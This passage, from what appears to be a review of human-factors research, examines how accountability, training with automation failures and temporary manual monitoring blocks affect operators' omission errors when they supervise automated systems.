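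A supervisor can learn little from results about how careful an operator is. Suppose that a plant's automation misses ten problems a year, and that one in ten of those the operator also overlooks is later discovered. If a careless operator overlooks 40% of the problems the automation misses, each has a 4% chance (0.4 × 0.1) of being overlooked and later discovered, so the operator has a 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) of a clean record for the year. A careful operator who overlooks 20% has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰). Both will have clean records in most years, so a supervisor who rewards clean records will mostly reward luck.

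Outcome accountability may also discourage people from reporting their own misses. Fox and Staw (1979) found that decision makers were most likely to defend an earlier decision by putting more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. An operator who expects to answer for results has a similar motive to say nothing when he discovers too late that he overlooked a leak. If he says nothing, his employer also fails to learn that the automation missed it.

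An employer can partly avoid this problem as experimenters do, by planting failures and counting how many the operator catches. The employer can then base outcome accountability on actual results, at least for the kinds of failure that someone has thought to plant.

Process accountability also avoids the problem, because an employer can check whether an operator read a gauge without knowing whether anything was wrong. But the case that it reduces omissions is mostly inferred from other tasks. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick counted omissions, but the students who improved were accountable for performance and accuracy, which are closer to outcomes. Wilkins's players had to justify their strategies, but they had no automation misses to catch. The closest evidence comes from the pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation, and that finding is a correlation. None of these experiments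 compared omissions between people accountable for how they monitored and people accountable for how much they caught. People who shared a monitoring task did better when they expected individual feedback, but such feedback can cover both method and result.

The 1999 article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reports the comparison of students with and without an automated aid, in which nobody varied what the students were accountable for. The forecasting tournament's researchers nevertheless cite it as evidence for a contrary claim, that pilots improvised better during change when they were accountable for outcomes than when they were accountable for process.

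A log of checks records whether an operator opened a reading, but not whether the operator paid attention to it. In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot may have looked at them without paying attention. People may also learn to produce whatever the log counts. The forecasting tournament's designers counted links in written justifications and clicks on news stories, among other things, but told forecasters only in general terms how the scoring worked.

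### Accountability without the means to check

Critics of human oversight object that organisations often make people answerable for automated decisions without giving them the time, information or authority to check them. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes workplaces where time is short, managers set productivity targets, and people gradually stop scrutinising an AI system's output and routinely accept it. The article argues that this reliance is rational because the system has been helpful before and because incentives and superiors encourage it. On this view, an employer who demands justification without changing the targets is asking workers to resist pressures that the employer created.

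A second commentary, Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability*, concludes that the burden belongs to the people with power, the executives and technologists who run the system and design the human review. Cummings, writing mainly about military systems, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken a user's sense of moral agency and responsibility, and that this may erode accountability. An interface could then weaken the sense of responsibility that a manager later demands from its user.

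The flight simulation shows the limit of what can fairly be asked of an operator. Each gauge event stayed visible for ten seconds. An operator who reads every gauge once every T seconds, where T is at least ten, has a 10/T chance of catching an event that begins at a random moment. The operator would catch every event by reading the gauges every ten seconds, half by reading them every 20 seconds, and one in six by reading them once a minute. If other duties leave time for only one reading a minute, an operator who follows instructions exactly will still miss five events out of six. Blaming the operator for those five makes no sense, because whoever set the duties and the interval made most of the misses unavoidable.

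But the same example suggests dividing accountability in a way that answers much of the objection. The operator can be accountable for taking the readings, provided there is time to take them, the instruments are accurate and within reach, and the operator has the authority to act on what they show. The system can log each reading, as AutoCAMS does when an operator opens a hidden tank level. The manager who chose the schedule can be accountable for how many problems it leaves uncaught. The log also protects the operator, because it can show that a missed problem occurred between two readings taken on time.

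In a related proposal, Wilkins suggests holding operators accountable for selected duties. Nobody can attend to every part of a complex drone system at once, so its operator might answer for navigation, reconnaissance or flight control, depending on where human involvement matters most. Wilkins adds that earlier studies had tested whether accountable people behave differently, not whether accountability can steer them towards a chosen goal, and that nobody knows how long its effects last. The hospital game suggests that accountability can shift effort, but the players had not been told to lend more staff.

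How narrowly to define the duty is a separate choice. *Accountable for What?* compares civil servants who answer for implementing specific rules with those who answer for looser standards or have no predefined standard, and describes advantages and drawbacks of each approach. For monitoring, a specific list is easier to log and fairer to enforce, but an operator who answers for ten listed readings has less reason to check an eleventh. A looser duty, such as explaining how one kept watch over the whole plant, covers the eleventh reading too, but it gives the supervisor more room to decide after an accident that the operator should have looked there.

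## Does meeting automation failures in training reduce omissions?

An operator who is accountable for her readings may take every one on time and still not expect to find anything the automation has missed. Training with automation failures is meant to change that expectation. The most direct test of its effect on omissions is a small experiment in Berlin with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008).

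Twenty-four engineering students took part, and the researchers excluded one who did not follow the instructions. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to identify and repair faults by hand. On the second day, they learned to use the automated aid, which raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis when it detected a fault. The researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it.

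Practice with the aid lasted an hour and included ten faults. For half the students, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten faults correctly, so they had only the warning to rely on. For the other half, the aid missed two faults and diagnosed the remaining eight correctly. To make sure these students noticed both misses, the experimenters asked them to write down every fault and told them every 20 minutes how well they had done.

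All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. Students had to click an icon to confirm any fault they noticed. Bahner and colleagues counted an omission error if a student had not clicked the icon before a reading passed the outer limit of its target range.

| | Warned only | Warned and trained with misses |
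|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Omission error at the first miss | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission error at the second miss | 22.2% | 18.2% |

These percentages describe very few people. The figures for the first miss fit 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11, which leaves out two of the 23 students. If the training did nothing, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to it only about 7 times in 1,000, so it probably had some effect. The size of that effect is much less certain, because a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 19 to 81 percentage points. The training might keep anywhere from one in five to four in five operators from overlooking the first unannounced fault.

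The result for the second miss is just as imprecise. It fits 2 students out of 9 in one group and 2 out of 11 in the other, and the true difference could be anywhere from the warned-only students doing about 30 percentage points better than the trained ones to doing about 40 points worse.

### What one missed fault taught

If the averages are roughly right, the warned-only students learned about as much from one failure on the job as the trained students had from two failures in training. Across both misses, a warned-only student made about 1.02 omission errors on average and a trained student about 0.36. Nearly all of that difference (0.62 out of 0.66) comes from the first miss. If the groups perform equally well from then on, the training prevents about 0.6 omissions per operator, however long the operator stays in the job. That matters a lot if the first overlooked fault could be a chemical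 leak, and very little if faults are easy to fix later.

This calculation assumes that operators find out about the first fault they overlook. A fault in AutoCAMS lasts until someone repairs it, so a student who overlooked one had a good chance of discovering it later, when the readings were far out of range. At least five of the eight warned-only students who overlooked the tenth fault later caught the thirteenth. In a job where overlooked problems stay hidden, an operator would learn nothing from the first miss and be no better prepared for the next problem. Training could then prevent many more omissions, provided that its effect lasts through long periods in which the automation works.

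Some evidence suggests that people learn less from misses when nothing reveals them. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012), in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, had 52 students do the tasks of the flight battery for half an hour with an alarm for the gauges. In every ten minutes, the alarm missed one, two, four or five of the 16 malfunctions, depending on the group. Students caught 51% of the misses when the alarm missed one and 75% when it missed five, but the differences between the four groups were not significant. Even the students who met 15 misses in half an hour overlooked a quarter of them. As in Skitka's simulation, an overlooked gauge reset itself, so students had no sign of the mistake.

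The comparison with AutoCAMS is only suggestive, because the flight tasks also required students to hold a joystick and left little time to notice each malfunction. The alarm's misses did affect where students looked. By the end, those with the least reliable alarm spent about as much time looking at the gauges as 13 other students who had no alarm.

### Did the trained students catch more because they looked more?

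The trained students in Berlin opened about a third more readings while the aid was silent, but this may not explain their success at the first miss. Bahner and colleagues found no significant difference in checking between the students who caught that miss and those who overlooked it, though a comparison among 21 people could easily fail to detect a real difference. Most of the warned-only students overlooked the fault even though they opened a reading about every four seconds. Each reading stayed visible for ten seconds, so they typically had two or more in view at any moment.

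The count of mouse clicks includes every reading a student opened, whether or not it was relevant to the developing fault, and it doesn't measure whether the student took in what was on the screen. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that people can open all the right readings and learn nothing from them. In their first experiment, 18 people using an AutoCAMS aid followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had already opened every reading they needed to reject it. People who rejected the diagnosis spent much longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed it did not slow down.

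Experiencing misses may therefore change how people interpret their instruments more than how often they check them. Someone who has seen a fault develop without an alarm knows that an odd reading may be the only sign, whereas someone who has only been warned that this can happen may take the same reading for a passing fluctuation. The Berlin experiment doesn't test this, because it recorded what the students opened but not how they interpreted it.

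The feedback is another possible cause. Bahner and colleagues mention written fault records and comments from the experimenter only for the trained students. If the warned-only students did not receive the same treatment, the groups differed in more than their experience of failures. The trained students had also spent an hour with someone scoring their fault-finding, much like the individual feedback that kept people from slacking when they monitored in pairs. Separating the effect of feedback from the effect of failures would require another group that kept records and received feedback while the aid worked perfectly.

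### Misses and wrong diagnoses teach different lessons

Training with misses did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. About 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, in nearly equal numbers from the two groups. The training also hadn't changed how thoroughly students verified diagnoses. Before ordering repairs for the first nine faults, students in both groups had opened an average of 60% of the readings relevant to verifying the diagnosis. Students who later spotted the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of these readings, while those who followed it had opened only 49%.

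Bahner and colleagues also found no sign that some students were generally careless. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made no more omission errors than the rest and had checked just as much while the aid was silent.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) produced the opposite pattern. The aid gave some wrong diagnoses during training, and students who experienced them later verified its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it might fail. They did not check more while the aid was silent. The researchers noticed this pattern only while exploring the data afterwards, and Bahner and colleagues' 2008 experiment was planned partly to test whether failures really have such specific effects.

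These patterns fit what each group had seen in training. Students who trained with misses had twice found that the aid raised no alarm during a fault, but every diagnosis it gave them was correct. They therefore had good reason to distrust the absence of an alarm, but no reason to distrust the diagnoses. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, there really was a fault, so the alarm itself was correct.

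A false alarm, unlike a wrong diagnosis, shows that the detector itself makes mistakes. That may be why false alarms made people less willing to rely on the alarm's silence in the studies by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley and by Wiczorek and her colleagues, while wrong diagnoses in Berlin did not. The Berlin results are also compatible with the finding that people watched three displays about equally although one was much less reliable than another. Those displays all did the same job, and it is probably easier to tell an alarm from a diagnosis than to keep track of how reliable each of three similar alarms is.

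If people learn so specifically, training with one kind of failure could increase their trust in whatever did not fail. A later experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair facility. For some the facility worked perfectly, for others it sometimes failed to detect faults, and for the rest it detected faults but sometimes misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them faced both a missed fault and a misdiagnosed one. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with misses encountered the misdiagnosis. Across the experiment, misdiagnoses also led to many more errors than misses did. People who have learned to expect only missed faults may be less careful when the automation does report one.

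### One early wrong diagnosis

A failure can also have a lasting effect when people meet it at the start of their work instead of in training. In Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), *Misuse of automation*, 88 engineering students spent two days learning to manage faults by hand, then used an AutoCAMS aid that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once they had confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but imperfect and that they should always cross-check it.

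For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid then gave everyone either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had encountered the early failure, 2 (4.5%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 (20.4%) of the 44 who had not.

Reichenbach and colleagues explain the result by two opposing processes. Each correct diagnosis increases trust a little and makes cross-checking seem less necessary. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, which reinforces the habit of skipping. A failure has the opposite, much stronger effect. In this experiment, the students who had experienced the early failure kept opening nearly all the necessary readings until the end of the session, even as their trust in the aid recovered.

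The difference is based on only 11 errors, so its size is uncertain. It also concerns wrong advice. A student who accepted a wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS would find the mistake hard to ignore, because the alarm stayed red after the repair and the student had to keep controlling the faulty system by hand. Nothing comparable happens when an operator overlooks a gauge that soon returns to normal.

### Three early errors that changed nothing

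A much larger experiment found no benefit from early errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, one after another, and judged whether the value shown above each table was correct for a particular year and type of emission. The researchers had written all the values themselves to control the errors.

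Some participants saw only correct values for the first three tables, while the others saw only wrong ones. Everyone then saw the same seven remaining tables in random order, four with wrong values and three with correct ones. Beck and colleagues expected the first three tables to shape people's opinion of the AI and so affect how many errors they accepted afterwards, but the two groups did not differ meaningfully in this. Participants who had started with wrong values rejected slightly more correct values later, but the researchers regard that difference as too small to rely on.

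The experiment was large enough to detect an effect like the one in Berlin. If early errors had prevented mistakes only at the first wrong value in the last seven tables, by the same 62 percentage points as at the first miss in AutoCAMS, the average difference across the four wrong values would still have been about 15 points. With nearly 1,400 people on each side of the comparison, the researchers would almost certainly have detected it.

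Early errors may have had so little effect partly because participants got no feedback on them. Beck and colleagues mention none, and without it, someone who accepted a wrong value couldn't learn that the AI had failed. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants caught about four in five of the simpler errors, such as a misspelled number or a value from the wrong year. If the first three tables contained errors of that kind, most people would have noticed at least one without feedback.

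The design of the task probably mattered as well. All participants had seen a positive and a negative example before starting, so even those who began with three correct values knew what a wrong one looked like. Every screen then asked them directly whether the value was correct. If both groups were already checking each value, early errors could add little. Beck and colleagues consider this explanation and also suggest another, that people arrive with firm beliefs about AI that a few examples do not shift.

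There is some evidence that firm beliefs about automation affect performance. About 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong values. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. But attitudes were not randomly assigned, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that make them better at reading tables.

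Some errors could not be caught through suspicion alone. Participants caught only 31% of wrong values when spotting them required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying. Failures in training can teach operators to check the automation, but those who can't interpret what they see will need a different kind of training.

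The experiment also varied how much work it took to report an error. Some participants only had to mark a value as wrong, while others also had to type in the correct one. The extra step made people mark fewer values as wrong and accept more errors. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct values. An employer who wants operators to report what the automation misses should therefore be careful about requiring a long form for each report.

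These findings provide little evidence about omissions, because the task showed people a suggestion every time and asked them to judge it, so they never had to notice that a value was missing. The null result does show that exposure to errors doesn't reliably make people better at catching later ones, even errors of the same kind.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This seems to conflict with the experiment two years earlier in which training with misses reduced omission errors from 80% to 18.2%.

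Part of the conflict depends on what "prevent" means. Nearly one in five trained students still overlooked each of the two missed faults, and about three-quarters of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis. The claim agrees with every experiment described so far if preventing automation bias means eliminating it, but it is too strong if readers take it to mean that training makes no difference.

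The claim also covers two different kinds of training, telling people about failures and letting them experience some. Bahner and colleagues compared these directly by warning everyone in their experiment about failures but letting only half experience the automation's misses. The warning alone was clearly not enough to prevent omissions. Similarly, in Skitka's experiment on student crews, explaining automation bias had no measurable effect on omissions.

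But experience is not always better than explanation. Skitka's explanation reduced commission errors in crews who had no special training with failures, while the participants who met three wrong values in a row at the start of *Bias in the Loop* gained nothing from them. Those participants lacked the feedback that people got in the successful Berlin experiments. The trained students in Berlin were told about the faults they had missed, and anyone who accepted the early wrong diagnosis in the 2010 experiment saw the alarm stay red. People probably have to discover that the automation has failed, and see what they overlooked, before a failure changes how they work. No experiment described here has tested this by giving feedback to some people and withholding it from others.

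The distinction between omission and commission errors also explains some of the disagreement. Researchers would conclude that training does not work if they trained people with misses but counted only commission errors, or if they used wrong diagnoses but measured only checking while the automation was silent. The review's claim covers both kinds of error, so it leaves out the possibility that training reduces one kind but not the other.

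However, the evidence that training reduces omissions comes mainly from one first miss and 21 students, who had experienced the training failures earlier the same day. The experiment with 45 people adds a test after a week, but its clearest result is a warning about misdiagnoses. Nobody has shown the benefit on a larger scale, so it is reasonable to doubt that failure-exposure training would do much for omissions in a real control room.

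Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function, although their experiment did not test such training. For the AutoCAMS aid, that would mean staging both misses and wrong diagnoses. If distrust learned about one function does not spread to the others, a system with ten functions might need ten kinds of staged failure.

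## Does handing the monitoring task back to a person for a while help?

Staged failures take planning, and after training an operator may not see another one for months. A simpler way to expose operators to faults is to hand monitoring back to them for a while during ordinary work, so that they have to find every fault themselves.

Manual blocks are a form of adaptive task allocation, which engineers first proposed to relieve pilots. A pilot would do a job by hand in quiet periods, and the computer would take it over when the pilot had too much to do. The monitoring experiments instead return a job to the person because the person has become too detached from it.

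Something has to trigger the switch between automatic and manual control. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) describes four possible triggers. A critical event, such as more targets appearing on a radar screen, is easy to define, but it may not happen when the pilot needs help. Measured performance reflects the individual, but it reveals a problem only after performance has dropped, and operators of highly automated systems may do little that can be measured. Physiological signals are available continuously, but their value depends on how well they track a person's mental state. A model of how performance changes over time lets designers plan switches in advance, but it may be wrong.

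The experiments on missed faults used two of these triggers, one based on a model and the other on measured performance. The model was very simple. Earlier work had shown that detection was poor after about 20 minutes under automation, so the researchers scheduled a manual block for everyone after 40 minutes.

### Ten minutes at the gauges

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested both triggers with the flight battery. An earlier account of the work appears in the navy collection edited by Morrison. Eighteen people without flight training did three 30-minute sessions, split into nine ten-minute blocks. As in the team's earlier experiments, they tracked the target and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and missed some malfunctions.

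One group took over monitoring the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, after which the automation resumed with a warning. In a second group, only people whose detection rate up to then was below a set criterion did so. In a control group, the automation monitored the gauges throughout.

In the first 40 minutes, all three groups caught only about 35% of the faults that the automation missed. After the manual block, in which they watched the gauges themselves, the two adaptive groups caught about 62% on average. In the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, the adaptive groups caught about 60% and the controls roughly 30%, according to another paper in the navy collection, by Hilburn and colleagues.

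The two accounts differ in some details. Hilburn and colleagues describe four sessions instead of three. They also report that the advantage shrank over the following blocks, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 60% in the first block and an average of 62% over all of them. Both figures are approximate, so the discrepancy may be small. The small sample is a larger reason for caution, because 18 people were split into three groups, an average of six per group. The improvement was statistically significant, but its true size could be quite different.

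Parasuraman's team repeated the scheduled version with experienced pilots. Before the manual block, the pilots assigned to it detected as many of the faults the automation missed as a control group did. Afterwards they detected significantly more. The paper shows these results in a graph and does not give the number of pilots. Still, of the three remedies, only the manual block improved pilots' performance in these studies. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect, and the Berlin experiments on failure-exposure training used students. However, the pilots in the manual-block study worked on a laboratory simulation, and practice in real cockpits raises other questions.

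### Why the two triggers did equally well

The scheduled and performance-based groups improved by about the same amount, but this is weak evidence about which trigger is better, because most people in the two groups probably received identical treatment. Hilburn and colleagues give the criterion as 57%, far above the participants' average of 35%. Anyone in the performance-based group who scored below the criterion took over the gauges at the same time as the scheduled group and for the same length of time. A fair comparison would need a criterion that many participants met, so that the performance-based group had noticeably fewer manual blocks.

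A performance trigger is also much easier to use in a laboratory than at work. The experimenters planted the faults, so they could count how many each person missed. An employer would have to do the same, or use a substitute such as how often the operator opens a reading. Returning the task on a schedule requires no measurement, but it takes up the time of operators who were already monitoring well. Since the two triggers worked equally well, Parasuraman's team suggests choosing between them on other grounds, such as workload or what pilots prefer.

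### What a manual block might change

One explanation is that taking over the task gets the operator involved again. While the automation is off, the operator has to include the gauges in a regular scan of the displays, and this habit may last for a while after the automation resumes.

Manual monitoring may also help by giving people practice at seeing faults. In the flight-battery experiment by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, the gauges malfunctioned 16 times every ten minutes. Someone who catches three-quarters of malfunctions by hand sees 12 in a ten-minute block. If automation misses four of the 16 and the person backing it up catches 35% of those, that person sees one or two. Ten minutes of manual monitoring would therefore provide about twice as much practice as the previous 40 minutes under automation. With practice, people may need only a shorter glance to spot a deviating pointer.

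The change of activity might also refresh people's attention, as a break would. If so, detection should return to its starting level but not exceed it. The design guidelines in the navy collection describe a return to "a level comparable to that at the start of the experiment". If people began at 60% and averaged 35% over the first four blocks, they must have averaged about 27% in the other three. That is possible, since detection in the earlier experiments was poor after 20 minutes. But the 1996 paper describes detection as low throughout the first 40 minutes, which suggests that the manual block raised it above its starting level. That would require something more than refreshed attention, such as practice.

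The manual block also shows people how often faults occur. Suppose an operator believes that the automation misses one fault in five and that the gauges malfunction about once every five minutes. She will expect one miss every 25 minutes. If she then monitors the gauges by hand and sees 12 malfunctions in ten minutes, she should expect a miss about every four minutes. She would have reason to look more often once the automation resumes, even if she felt no more involved and had become no better at recognising faults.

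If a manual block helps by showing people how often faults occur, an employer could perhaps display the number of faults per hour instead. But Skitka's students missed many events even though they overestimated how often their aid failed, so an accurate figure may not change how people monitor. Some versions of the flight battery also light a red lamp whenever the automation deals with a fault, so participants who notice the lamp could learn the fault rate without touching the gauges.

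The 1996 experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the control group kept using the automation throughout, with no change of activity, extra practice or new information about faults. The controls also had no reason to think they might soon have to run the gauges themselves, whereas people who had done so once might have kept watching the gauges in case it happened again.

Separating the explanations would require more comparison groups. One could rest for ten minutes instead of doing the manual block, and another could read how often faults occur. A third could monitor by hand for ten minutes with no faults, which would involve people in the task without giving them practice at spotting malfunctions. None of the manual-block experiments described here included such groups.

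*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates monitoring with a network of simple units whose behaviour emerges from the links between them. The model reproduces the benefit of a manual block, the decline in monitoring under automation, the effect of varying the automation's reliability and the effect of task complexity. One mechanism could therefore be enough to explain all four findings. But several different models could reproduce the same results, so this model's success is weak evidence that people work in the same way.

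### Should the operator or the computer decide?

Designers often assume that operators should control when a task moves between them and the automation, or at least be able to refuse the change. Hilburn and colleagues found no experiments testing this assumption, so they ran two of their own.

In one study, participants watched the gauges and managed the fuel by hand, while tracking could switch to automation for two minutes at a time. Participants decided when to switch in two of the four 20-minute sessions. In the other two, the computer decided, with a warning on the screen shortly before each change. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had the computer copy the timing of switches that another participant had chosen. In preliminary results, switching slightly worsened overall performance under both arrangements, but less so when participants were in control.

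Their other experiment compared three ways of assigning the manual block. Some participants had to take over the gauges if their detection rate was below 57%, while others below that rate could refuse. A third group took over on a schedule. Initial results again showed better monitoring for several blocks afterwards, with no clear advantage for any group. The researchers had not finished analysing the data.

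In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, control over switching looked more like a burden. In one experiment, students could press the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds. Each had a counterpart who experienced the same switches without choosing them. The students in control managed their fuel less accurately and rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for their counterparts. Bailey and colleagues argue that deciding when to use the automation had become a task in itself. The students had to make that decision much more often than participants in the experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, because the automation lasted only ten seconds at a time instead of two minutes. That may be why control was a burden here but a slight advantage in Hilburn's experiment.

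Bailey and colleagues also let a computer decide on the basis of brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp measured fast beta waves and slower alpha and theta waves, and the computer calculated an index of engagement from the ratio

beta / (alpha + theta).

It updated the index every two seconds and used it to switch tracking between the student and the automation. Here too, each student had a counterpart who received the same switches regardless of the counterpart's own brain activity.

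This experiment did measure omissions, because the automation left some gauge faults for the students to find. Students whose own brain activity controlled the switching caught 86.6% of them, and their counterparts caught 77.1%. The difference was not significant, but with 18 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 percentage points worse to 27 points better, so a useful gain remains possible. When students pressed the space bar themselves, they caught 88.8% and their counterparts 81.7%, also not a significant difference.

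We can learn little about manual blocks from these experiments, because the gauges stayed under automation throughout and only the tracking switched between automation and a person. A manual block makes the gauges the person's job, rather than adding a tracking job that competes with them for attention.

Fatigue is a reason not to let operators alone decide when to use automation. In a small study in Morrison's collection, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let people automate tracking whenever they liked during two parts of a 100-minute session. In the earlier part, those who managed their fuel worst used the automation most, but in the later part, when participants were more tired, those who managed it worst seldom used the automation, even though they needed the help.

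A similar failure seems even more likely with monitoring, because someone who has stopped looking at the gauges has no reason to ask to do the task manually for a while.

### The cost of switching too often

A trigger that responds to workload can make control switch back and forth between the pilot and the computer, as Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) describe in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*. In their scenario, the computer takes over a task because the pilot is overloaded, then returns it when the situation quickly settles. Resuming control takes effort, which raises the pilot's workload and causes the computer to take over again.

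Switching every ten minutes seems to do no harm. In the 1991 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 people without flight training did three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then worked with one task automated for ten minutes, then did all three by hand again. They repeated this cycle in four sessions. Their performance after the automated period was no worse than before it. During automation, they did better at the two tasks they still did by hand, but this benefit was reliable only early in the experiment. With practice, people improved at doing all three tasks by hand but not much at working alongside the automation, so the automation helped them less.

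Scallen and colleagues tried much faster switching with six pilots, who averaged about 3,700 flying hours. Tracking alternated between the pilot and the automation every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, while the pilot watched the gauges and managed the fuel by hand. In the main measurements, tracking error increased with longer cycles and was significantly higher at 60 seconds than at 15, even though the researchers concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance.

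Cycle length made no difference to tracking in the first 15 seconds after each return to manual control. The extra error with longer cycles must therefore have come later in each manual period, so the difficulty does not seem to have been in taking over. Cycle length also did not affect how quickly pilots responded to the gauges or how many gauge events they missed, but with six pilots and ten events in each five-minute run, the study could have detected only a large effect.

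Other evidence does suggest that switching harms performance. Participants in the first experiment by Hilburn and colleagues switched between three and ten times per session, and those who switched more did worse on all three measures of performance. Among the students who switched with the space bar, the number of switches accounted for 69% of the variation in tracking error. But Bailey and colleagues had told these students to use the automation when they felt their performance slipping, so those who tracked badly would press the bar more often even if switching did no harm.

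Bailey and colleagues analysed the number of switches only for the students who controlled them. A better test would look at their counterparts, who had the same switches without asking for them. If counterparts with many switches also tracked worse than those with few, the switching itself would be the likely cause.

None of this is a strong objection to an occasional manual block. The experiments that raise concerns switched tasks every few seconds or minutes, while the 1996 experiment returned the gauges to manual control once in an hour and a half. The concern matters more for a system that continuously monitors operators and takes a task away, or returns it, whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. Such a system would need a minimum period between switches.

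### Attempts to repeat the result

The pilot experiment supports the 1996 result, as does a related one with repeated manual blocks, but both came from the same laboratory. A later experiment with more participants, reported in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013), did not find the effect. It compared the original flight battery with a newer version, MATB-II, on both an old cathode-ray screen and a flat one. Participants in these four groups took over the gauges halfway through the experiment. A fifth group used the original battery on the old screen with no manual block.

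The manual block did not significantly affect how many of the automation's misses people detected, although detection differed between the two versions of the battery. Mustapha Mouloua worked on both this study and the 1996 experiment, so the two are not fully independent, but his involvement makes it less likely that unfamiliarity with the method caused the result.

This failure casts doubt on a benefit as large as the one reported in the 1990s, but the study had only 60 participants and could easily have missed a smaller one. If each of the five groups had 12 people, and they varied about as much as the students in Bailey's experiments, a comparison of two groups would have detected a gain of 30 percentage points nearly nine times in ten, but a gain of 15 points only about one time in three. Small experiments with significant results also tend to overstate effects, so a true gain well below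 30 points would fit both studies.

Lyu, Li and Lee tested a related idea in a flight simulator in *The Effects of Adaptive Automation on Pilots' Flight Control Performance*. Twenty-six student pilots each made two flights. In one, the autopilot flew until the engine shut down after 42 minutes. The other flight was the same, except that the students flew by hand for two minutes at the 10- and 30-minute marks. They did not know beforehand whether or when they would have to take over, or when the engine would fail.

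An eye tracker recorded where the students looked. Lyu and colleagues left out the periods of manual flight, and the same periods of the comparison flight, so the counts cover only the time when the autopilot was flying.

| Average number of glances while the autopilot flew | Autopilot throughout | With two manual periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude indicator (the aircraft's tilt) | 60.7 | 139.3 |
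| Altimeter | 34.4 | 72.7 |
| Vertical speed indicator | 10.8 | 31.3 |
| Airspeed indicator | 33.9 | 39.7 |
| Outside view | 1,020.3 | 859.8 |

All the differences except the one for airspeed were significant. Four minutes of manual flying roughly doubled how often students checked the altimeter and the attitude indicator during the rest of the cruise. They also handled the engine failure more steadily, although it happened about ten minutes after they had last flown by hand. Their sideways tilt was smaller on average (6.4 degrees against 9.2), and their tilt and pitch fluctuated less.

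This is the best evidence from a separate laboratory that a short manual period makes people look at their instruments more once the automation resumes. The students had no faults to find during the manual periods, so practice at spotting faults cannot explain the extra glances. They may have looked more because they felt involved in the task again, or because they expected to have to take over again. But the experiment did not test whether the extra glances would have helped them detect failures. The only failure Lyu and colleagues describe was an engine shutdown, which a pilot would notice without checking the altimeter.

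## How long do the gains last, and can repetition renew them?

Nearly all the evidence on the three remedies comes from a single day. Operators may stay in a job for years, so employers need to know whether a gain will last at least until next month. In the flight-simulator study with two short periods of manual flying, the engine failed about ten minutes after the students had last flown by hand. Few experiments on any of the remedies tested people after a much longer delay.

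| Remedy | What the researchers counted | Time from the remedy to the last test |
|---|---|---|
| One ten-minute manual block | Automation misses detected | 40 or 70 minutes (accounts differ) |
| Two ten-minute manual blocks | Automation misses detected | 40 minutes |
| Training with misses, 23 students | Omission errors | Same day |
| Training with misses or misdiagnoses, 45 people | Errors after both kinds of failure | One week |
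| One early wrong diagnosis, 88 students | Wrong diagnoses accepted | About two hours |
| Accountability, students and pilots | Omission and commission errors | No later test |

Only the experiment with 45 people left a week between training and testing. After training, participants' trust in the automation differed depending on which failures they had met, but those differences disappeared during the three-hour test. Trust is not the same as detection, so we can't tell from this how quickly any effect on errors faded.

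### Two manual blocks in two hours

The gain from a single manual block shrank after the automation resumed. Parasuraman and his colleagues suspected that people were becoming less involved in the task again. In a paper in Morrison's navy collection, they describe an experiment on whether a second block could renew the gain.

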